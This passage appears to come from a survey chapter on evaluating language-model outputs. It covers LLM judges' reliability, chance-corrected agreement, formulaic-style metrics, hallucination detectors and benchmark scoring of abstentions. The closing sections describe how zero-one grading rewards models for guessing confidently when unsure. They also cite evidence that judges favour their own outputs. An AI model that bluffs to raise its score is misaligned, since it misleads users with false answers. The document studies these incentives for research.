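If fluency means correct, readable sentences, it probably separates them very little. Some evaluators have stopped measuring it for this reason, and where they still do, the grades can be hard to interpret. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges graded 320 summaries that experts had also rated. Agreement is 1 when perfect and 0 at the level of chance:

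| Property | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

On fluency, the judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. So did untrained human raters, whose agreement with the experts was −0.39 over the full dataset. When nearly all the texts are good, a small difference in strictness can make agreement negative, so these results don't necessarily mean that the raters preferred bad writing. For example, if experts gave every summary a 5 and a judge gave every summary a 4, the agreement statistic would be about −1, even though the scores differed by only one grade.

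Bunched scores can also come from a judge that can't tell good texts from bad ones, so it helps to test the same judge on weaker texts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) did this for translations and summaries, though not for fluency specifically. Scores bunched near the top on reference texts, but every judge gave lower and more varied scores to real system outputs, so the bunching came from the choice of texts.

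There is some evidence that models' fluency in English still varies. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real requests from Chinese users into English at different levels of proficiency, and gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 openly available models. Less fluent prompts got less fluent answers. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but their answers did reflect a prompt's weak vocabulary or poor organisation. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt, on a four-point scale, raised the overall quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. The effect is small, and the study's definition of fluency includes how well a text develops its ideas. Still, the result suggests that testing models only with well-written prompts will miss some of the variation in fluency.

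### Measures of formulaic style

Smooth, grammatical text can still annoy readers because it sounds like every other chatbot. People often call such writing "slop", and researchers have begun to measure it. Perplexity doesn't help, because stock phrases are predictable and so lower a text's perplexity.

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, counted four habits in 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages by 18 models:

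| Habit | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | exceeding the word limit for the task | 35% |
| Repeated openers | starting several answers to one task with the same five words | 30% |
| Paragraph rhythm | paragraphs that vary less in length than people's do | 20% |
| Stock constructions | using listed phrases and punctuation more often than people do | 15% |

To score openers, the program samples up to ten answers to each task and finds the share $p$ that use the most common opener. With ten answers, $p$ can't be lower than 0.1, so the score is $100 \times (p - 0.1)/0.9$, which ranges from 0 to 100. If six of the ten answers use the same opener, the score is 56.

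Kimi K2.6 had the lowest overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6. Only Mistral Large kept an unambiguous rank when Roongta and colleagues resampled the tasks, so the other ranks are unreliable. Their employer, Slashy, also publishes a ranking based on the same habits, but it weights them differently and includes visitors' votes. That ranking rates Muse Spark 1.1 the cleanest model, while the paper places it seventeenth of 18.

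The separate counts are more informative. Some supposed signs of machine writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", were no more common in the typical model's writing than in people's. Em dashes were far more common, at 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words depending on the model, compared with at most 0.04 in the human texts. But those texts were tweets, blog posts, chat messages and old office emails, so a comparison with published books might give quite different results.

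The choice of comparison also affects measures of vocabulary. Roongta and colleagues found that every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts, which were casual writing. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found that newer models write news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models do. The findings don't conflict, because only the first compares models with people.

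Fixed phrase lists miss repeated sentence structures. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each word with its part of speech and counts recurring sequences, so "a quiet sense of wonder" and "a deep feeling of loss" count as the same sequence. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a language model to detect openings that praise or acknowledge the question and closings that offer more help.

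None of these counts shows that readers mind. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors whether news articles and short answers were slop. The editors agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. GPT-5's labels matched the editors' no better, and it labeled 8% of texts as slop, compared with 34% for the editors. Because the editors agreed so little, it is hard to say whether GPT-5 was wrong. However, the editors tended to highlight the same passages, so they may have noticed the same faults and disagreed about how many make a text slop.

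The AI-like style seems to come largely from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the same human-written openings before and after post-training, at matched lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the continuations written before post-training and 98.5% of those written after. The features a detector picks up may not bother a reader, but a change this large shows that training can transform a model's style while its grammar stays good.

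### Other languages and translated training data

Language models are less likely to write fluently in languages with little training text. Developers can add text machine-translated from English, but it often sounds unnatural, and a model trained on it may write the same way.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, tested this with small models that differed mainly in their training data. Some learned from web pages originally written in the target language, and others from English pages that one of three systems had translated. On multiple-choice tests, the models with translated data did better, and the choice of translation system made almost no difference. Such tests don't require a model to write anything, so the researchers also compared fluency, first with an LLM judge and then with people:

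| | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Who compared | DeepSeek V3.1 | raters who didn't know which model wrote what |
| Texts | continuations of 100 sentence openings per language | pairs of continuations, with ties allowed |
| Languages | German, Spanish, Finnish, Italian, Swedish | Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish, Spanish, Norwegian Bokmål |
| Number of human judgments | | 482, from 20 in Spanish to 243 in Swedish |
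| Result | translated data matched or beat original-language data | original-language data won more often in five of the six languages |

The judge passed two checks. It ranked larger models above smaller ones from the same family, as expected. It also ranked the models trained on translations from the two versions of Tower+, a large translation model, above the one trained on translations from OPUS-MT, a much smaller system. Native speakers had ranked the translations themselves in the same order.

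However, the judge and the people disagreed on the main question. The judge found no loss of fluency from translated data, but in every language except Bokmål, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, people preferred the models trained on original text. The human evidence is thin. Half the judgments were in Swedish, and Spanish had only 20, so few that chance alone would produce a split of 12 to 8 or wider about half the time. The human comparison also pooled the three translation systems, which the judge scored separately. Still, a judge can rank translation systems correctly but miss an unnatural quality they all share, and the two checks wouldn't have revealed this.

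A test of Norwegian idioms supports people's preference for original text. Models trained on Norwegian web pages completed idioms better throughout training than models trained on translations. They did better even in Bokmål, where people had preferred the writing of the models trained on translations.

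## How reliable and valid are the scores?

Repeating a word overlap or perplexity calculation with the same settings gives the same score. An LLM judge's score may change, because the judge usually generates text partly at random. Reliability is therefore mainly a problem for LLM judges, but every kind of scorer has problems with validity.

### Repeating the measurement

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

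$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the runs that favoured answer A, favoured answer B or ended in a tie, and $N$ is 50. The average flip rate was 13.6%, so about one verdict in seven differed from the most common verdict for its pair. Most pairs were much more stable, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. But eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also call a tie.

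These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, and the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges graded them separately. The order of the two answers also varied from run to run, which may have caused some of the flips. On pairs like these, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs.

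A cheaper remedy is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable one. Yagubyan found that this reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it, possibly because of small differences in how the company's servers process each request. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of judges that grade essays, traced 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to the temperature, depending on the judge. The temperature hardly affected how strict each judge was.

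Averages over many outputs are steadier than individual scores, though not always steady enough to rank similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 outputs per task ten times on faithfulness and other measures. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper therefore recommends reading the ranking as a few broad tiers.

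The answers of the model being scored can vary too. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Even a perfectly reliable scorer would have given those chatbots different marks on different days.

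### Changing the prompt, the order or the judge

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried it on ten of the questions. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

A larger effect appears in *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), which tested six models on 200 invented expressions that sound like Persian idioms or proverbs. One prompt asked whether the expression was real, and the other whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the inventions as genuine with one wording and 3.5% with the other. GPT-4.1 varied less, accepting 21.5% and 7.5%. A hallucination judge answers a similar kind of question, so it makes sense to test it with both wordings.

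Extra information in the prompt can also change a judge's scores. Chaudhary and colleagues told an early version of Gemini that an expert had given a summary a rating from the wrong end of the scale. Only 3% of its relevance grades and 6% of its fluency grades stayed the same, compared with 31% of its grades for agreement with the article.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend that developers check whether a judge's scores are stable before comparing them with people's. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt, then estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the texts. That share should be above 0.7, by a convention from psychological testing. They treat a thoroughly rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check.

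Judges that compare two answers can also favour one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have chosen the first position about half the time. They define position bias as the distance between a judge's actual rate and one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which would be a split of about 69 to 31 if there were no ties. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge they tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, so repeating the same comparisons would not have revealed its bias. Swapping the answers reveals the bias, and averaging the verdicts from both orders largely cancels it.

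Different judges may also reach different verdicts. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the questions, but two judges guessing at random between two verdicts would have agreed on about half.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Yagubyan's judges had a kappa of 0.51.

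The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In this invented example, a person and a judge each label two sets of 100 answers:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it hallucinated | 41 | 81 |
| Only the person does | 9 | 9 |
| Only the judge does | 9 | 9 |
| Both label it clean | 41 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
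| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

In Set 2, the person and the judge each label 90% of the answers hallucinated, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A judge that labelled 90 answers hallucinated at random would agree with the person as often, on average. The raw agreement doesn't show that the judge recognised only one of the ten answers that the person considered clean.

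Hosseini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models translate English idioms into Persian ones. People labelled 94% of Qwen3-235B's translations as hallucinated, meaning that the model had invented an expression or translated the idiom word for word. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the translations, its labels matched people's 73% of the time, but kappa was only 0.15. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 0.06.

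The lopsided labels don't fully explain these judges' poor results. A judge that labelled every translation as hallucinated would have agreed with people 94% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 applied that label to only about 60% of the translations, and it often mistook an invented expression for a real idiom with the wrong meaning. On a better model's translations, where people's labels were more balanced, Gemini agreed with people 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

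### The same answer in another language

A judge should give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among multiple raters, treating each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the individual results in the paper average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

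The low average combines two quite different situations. Fu and Liu used the datasets' own reference answers, so the judge should have accepted all of them. A judge that rejects only a few will have lopsided labels, and kappa can be low even if the judge is rarely wrong. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two languages |
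|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama-3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3 have almost the same kappa, but only Llama-3.3 is erratic. GPT-4o has the highest kappa but rejects a third of the reference summaries, although some of those summaries may be poor. An average kappa is therefore not enough to choose a judge. A better test would include many wrong answers.

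On question answering, verdicts in German and Spanish were among the most consistent with those in English, while those in Arabic and Telugu, for which models have less training text, tended to be less consistent. Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, was no more consistent overall than GPT-4o. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used judges in such settings and found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much. Most of the papers relied on a single judge, and the survey lists only one that combined several.

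### What the metrics tracked in 2020

A reliable score is useful only if it also measures the right thing. The classic test for summaries is *SummEval*, in which Fabbri and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics with experts' grades for summaries of 100 news articles. Each figure below is a Kendall's tau between a metric's ranking of 17 summarization systems and the experts' ranking. The experts' "consistency" grade measured how faithful a summary was to its article.

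| Metric | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-3 (three-word sequences) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| METEOR (words and synonyms) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| CHRF (sequences of letters) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

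With only 17 systems, a tau below about 0.35 could easily arise by chance, and small differences between metrics mean little. Still, many metrics tracked consistency and fluency better than relevance, which is odd for ROUGE, since it is meant to measure relevance.

Fabbri and colleagues thought the result for consistency might depend on the systems of the time, which mostly copied from the article and rarely rephrased it. A copied sentence is usually faithful, and it also shares long sequences of words with the reference summaries, whose writers drew on the same article. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because the length of the copied passages predicted the consistency grades about as well as the best metrics did. That measure would give a modern model a low score for paraphrasing accurately.

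Consistency also varied little, with 12 of the 17 systems averaging at least 4.8 out of 5. Metrics could get credit for giving low scores to the few that hallucinated badly, and small random differences determined much of the rest of the ranking.

### Metrics that disagree with one another

Later metrics for hallucination didn't clearly solve the problem. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, a study subtitled "The Mirage of Hallucination Detection", tested six sets of metrics on four datasets. They included 37 models and five decoding methods, which are rules for picking the next token. Two of the datasets came with labels to compare the metrics with:

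| Data | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | Q² | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, three sets of conversations (average) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, conversations | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Critic is an entailment classifier trained on conversations, Q² generates questions and compares the answers, and UniEval is a trained evaluator. The first two columns use a different measure of agreement from the last two, so comparing figures within a column is safer. Guessing would score around 0.5 in every column.

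Critic worked well on Begin, which resembles its training data, but no better than guessing on HaluEval. Q² did best on HaluEval's questions but much worse on its conversations. GPT-4 was the only scorer that stayed well above guessing on every dataset, with an average of 0.74. A combination of five metrics averaged 0.72 but failed on HaluEval's conversations.

The metrics mostly didn't correlate with one another, and where two did seem to agree, the agreement could be illusory. In two parts of Begin, UniEval and an embedding-based metric were right on many of the same conversations, but only because both labelled every response as hallucinated and most responses were. Set 2 in the kappa example has the same problem.

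Kulkarni and colleagues also expected larger models to hallucinate less, but only GPT-4's scores showed this consistently. The other metrics' scores sometimes stayed flat or got worse as models grew. The metrics are probably at fault, but this isn't certain because the human labels didn't cover the answers used for this comparison. Scores from GPT-4 and most of the other metrics did indicate fewer hallucinations with decoding methods that favour the most probable text than with random sampling.

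### When the standard itself is wrong

Some hallucination detectors need no source because they measure a model's uncertainty, for example through perplexity or semantic entropy. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are wrong. Many papers labelled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer matched the reference in meaning, then retested the detectors.

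The biggest drops came with answers by Mistral-7B, a small model, to questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives the share of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer that each detector ranked correctly:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 85% | 58% |
| Eigenscore | 87% | 67% |
| Semantic entropy | 84% | 73% |

Eigenscore measures how much a model's internal representations differ between several answers to one question. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity. This percentage is the loss divided by the later, lower score, and dividing by the original score gives 31%. Guessing ranks 50% of pairs correctly, so the most informative comparison may be that perplexity fell from 35 percentage points above guessing to 8. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, had smaller losses, and on trivia questions both perplexity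 and semantic entropy did better with the judge's labels.

Answer length explains much of why the detectors seemed to perform better than they did. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently got a ROUGE-L score below 0.3, even if they were correct. Some detectors' scores also depend strongly on length, and Eigenscore's correlation with it was above 0.8 for both models. The detectors and the labels therefore agreed partly because both depended on length. In one experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised the measured performance from 85% to 96% without adding any information.

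The paper also tested length itself as a detector, this time with models that had seen five example answers. The length of a single answer ranked 69% of Mistral's pairs correctly, compared with 73% for semantic entropy and 64% for perplexity. For Llama, length ranked 67% correctly, semantic entropy 77% and perplexity 78%. Variation in length across ten answers reached 75% for Llama, but it is already a crude measure of disagreement between samples. Length is a strong baseline that new detectors should have to beat, and semantic entropy beat it, though not by much.

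All of this depends on the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, which served as the judge. Three people checked 200 of these verdicts, including many chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Kappa with the human verdict was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. The judge missed only 4% of the wrong answers, but the people considered about a quarter of the answers it marked wrong to be right.

What such errors do to a test depends on whether they are related to the detector's scores. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked right that are truly wrong. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the detector, then

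$$\text{measured} - 0.5 = (a - b)\,(\text{true} - 0.5)$$

where "true" and "measured" are the shares of pairs that the detector ranks correctly under perfect labels and under the judge's labels. In the human check, $a$ was 0.74, and the published figures imply that $b$ was about 0.03. A detector that truly ranks 80% of pairs correctly would then seem to rank 71%. Every detector would look worse than it is, but the order of the detectors would be right.

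Errors related to answer length are more serious. If the judge tends to mark long, correct answers as wrong, it favours detectors that respond to length, as ROUGE did, though probably less strongly. The paper's finding that wrong answers tend to be longer also relies on the judge's labels. People would need to label a random sample of short and long answers to settle this, since a sample of conflicting cases isn't typical.

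### Do the three scores measure different things?

Separate scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency are useful only if one can change without the others, but people don't always judge these properties separately. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers grade every summary, in addition to the experts. The crowd workers gave the summary with "camera camera camera" an average of 3.2 for consistency, although the experts had all given it a 5. The workers seem to have treated clumsy repetition as a factual problem. Their grades for different properties were generally similar, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that an impression of overall quality influenced all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect.

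The experts distinguished the properties on individual summaries, but averaging their grades by system almost erases the distinction. Across the 17 systems, the experts' average grades for consistency and fluency have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, largely because two weak systems did badly on both. A metric that measured only fluency could therefore have looked like an excellent hallucination score. To tell which property a metric measures, researchers need texts that are good on one and bad on the other, like the three answers about the Moon.

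There is better evidence on how length affects LLM judges than on how fluency does. In 2023, judges often preferred longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges, with the highest at 0.010. However, they used one prompt that asked which answer was better overall, so a judge could show no length bias there and still give longer answers higher marks for truthfulness. LLM judges are also still sensitive to length in other tasks, such as grading search results.

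Judges may also rate their own outputs too highly. The survey of multilingual judges lists this with position and length among the main biases known since 2023, and the search-engine studies found that judges also favor outputs from models in their own family. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious form of this bias, but the judge may still give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, since models from different companies can write alike.

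A direct test would change one property of an output and leave the rest alone. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two general measures of this kind. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately damaged outputs that score lower than the originals, and stability is 1 minus the average change in score after an edit that should make no difference. A developer could apply these measures to each property separately. Garbling the grammar of a true answer should lower its fluency score but not its factuality score, and changing "once" to "twice" should do the reverse.

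A judge that grades a whole answer can be influenced by how well it is written. Scoring by claims should offer some protection from this halo effect, because the model that checks a claim usually sees only a short rewritten statement and some evidence.

### How much people agree

Most of these tests treat human judgment as the correct answer, but people disagree. In *SummEval*, chance-corrected agreement between the experts was 0.41 after the first round and rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the summaries on which they differed most. They could see one another's grades in the second round, so the higher figure partly reflects persuasion. Agreement between the crowd workers was 0.49. Their average grades had almost no correlation with those of the experts, so a metric validated against one group could correlate poorly with the other.

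Raters agree more when there is a clear right answer. Agreement was 0.80 among the three people who checked short factual answers for *The Illusion of Progress*. It was the same for consistency in the *SummEval* experts' final grades, but 0.59 for fluency and 0.41 for relevance.

Disagreement limits how well any scorer can appear to do. If raters' errors are random, the measured correlation between a scorer and people is

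$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{scorer}} \times R_{\text{people}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. If we take the agreement figures as rough reliabilities, a perfect relevance scorer would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.41} = 0.64$ with a single expert's grades. Averaging three experts raises the limit to about 0.82. For consistency, the limit with a single expert is already 0.89. A correlation of 0.6 with one person's grades could therefore be close to perfect for relevance and mediocre for faithfulness.

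The formula treats disagreement as noise, but two editors may have different and equally reasonable ideas of what is important. No single relevance score can then fully match both editors' grades, and averaging the grades gives a standard that neither editor uses.

### Ranking systems and grading single outputs

A score can rank systems well even if it grades individual outputs poorly. Suppose one system's true average grade is 0.1 higher than another's on a five-point scale, and grades for individual outputs vary around each system's average with a standard deviation of 1. If we compare one output from each, the better system gets the higher grade about 53% of the time. If we compare the averages of 1,000 outputs from each, the better system gets the higher average about 99% of the time.

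Automatic scores correlate weakly with human feedback on individual outputs. Ryan and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, score outputs using the instructions that human raters had used for tasks such as simplifying sentences and planning trips. Across five tasks, Kendall's tau between the models' scores and the human feedback ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. Some of that feedback was indirect, such as whether a programmer accepted suggested code, which limits how high the correlation could be.

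Good averages can also hide differences between systems. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, gave five models 200 prompts that they had edited to provoke hallucinations. Each model got a severe hallucination score on 107 to 114 of them, so the models look about equally bad. But the severe failures often occurred on different prompts, and the correlation between any two models' scores was only 0.04 to 0.19. Noise in the judge's scores may partly explain these low correlations. Still, a developer comparing the averages would learn little about which prompts each model gets wrong.

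Averaging scores over many outputs reduces random error but not bias. Suppose one system is worse than another by 0.1, but it writes long answers and the other writes short ones. If the judge adds 0.2 to the grades of long answers, the worse system will appear better by 0.1, and scoring more outputs will make this wrong ranking look more certain. Filters and training rewards depend on grades for individual outputs, so a score's high correlation with human rankings of systems is weak evidence that it suits either use.

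### Judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of judges, with about 541,000 verdicts collected in March and April 2026. MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences between chatbot answers. JudgeBench tests whether it can pick the objectively correct answer to questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The table gives kappa for both:

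| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The judges match people's preferences about equally well, but they differ widely in how well they judge correctness, with the best very good and the weakest poor. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A developer who chose a fact-checking judge by its agreement with people's preferences could therefore choose badly. The newer judges might have done better if the researchers had not switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models to keep the comparison even. Companies have also released stronger models since then.

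The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were low. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. However, if "first", "second" and "tie" are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so the judges are probably quite good at picking clear winners and bad at recognising ties.

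*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the size of each judge's errors with the typical difference between two trained human raters. The best judge's errors were smaller than that difference on only one of four sets of essays. Each judge was consistently too strict or too lenient, and correcting for this narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Averaging repeated grades of the same essay would not have helped much, because each judge's errors went in the same direction.

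Lee and colleagues had an expert rescore 50 responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had scored for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's score was within 10 points of the expert's on 45 of them, and the correlation between their scores was 0.68. However, the model had given 41 of the 50 responses a score of at least 80, so the sample is mainly evidence that it recognises blatant hallucinations. There were too few mild cases to tell how well it grades those.

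## How should a score treat "I don't know"?

A model that has no record of where Mary Anning died can guess, or it can answer "I don't know". This abstention makes no false claim but gives no information, so it is hard to grade with most scores. A model loses nothing by guessing if abstentions count as failures, but it can get full marks by never answering if they count as successes.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Since $p$ can't be negative, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. For example, a model that names a random date for each of 365 strangers' birthdays gives 364 false answers on average but still scores about one point, while a model that answers "I don't know" every time scores zero.

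A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention still earns 0, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so $t$ is the confidence above which answering pays:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if $p = 0.3$ | If $p = 0.7$ | If $p = 0.95$ |
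|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.95 |
| $t = 0.5$ | 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| $t = 0.9$ | 9 | −6 | −2 | +0.5 |

With a 70% chance of being right, a model should answer when $t$ is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

Giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for an error produces the same threshold. Many training experiments instead give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value $r$ for an abstention. Answering then has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. An abstention reward of 0 sets the threshold at 50%, and a reward of +0.5 sets it at 75%.

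### Benchmarks that reward guessing

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that zero-one grading is a main reason why hallucination persists. They begin with a statistical argument that a model that learns to predict text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

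Further training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by accuracy on well-known benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students bluff because a blank earns nothing.

They reviewed ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards to find out how common such grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, where an LLM judge grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help with the problem should get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

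An expanded version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

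Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The ranking also doesn't show which model knows more. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

This is the reason for their main proposal, the "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question itself. National exams such as India's JEE have long told candidates what a wrong answer costs. To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple check for hallucination to four models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score without and with the check:

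| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

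Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every score, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. The second column shows that even an unstated penalty makes the check worthwhile. The gains in the third column are weaker evidence for open rubrics because the researchers changed the check there. The prompt ruled out abstaining, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead.

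Stating the penalty on its own raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections and replies

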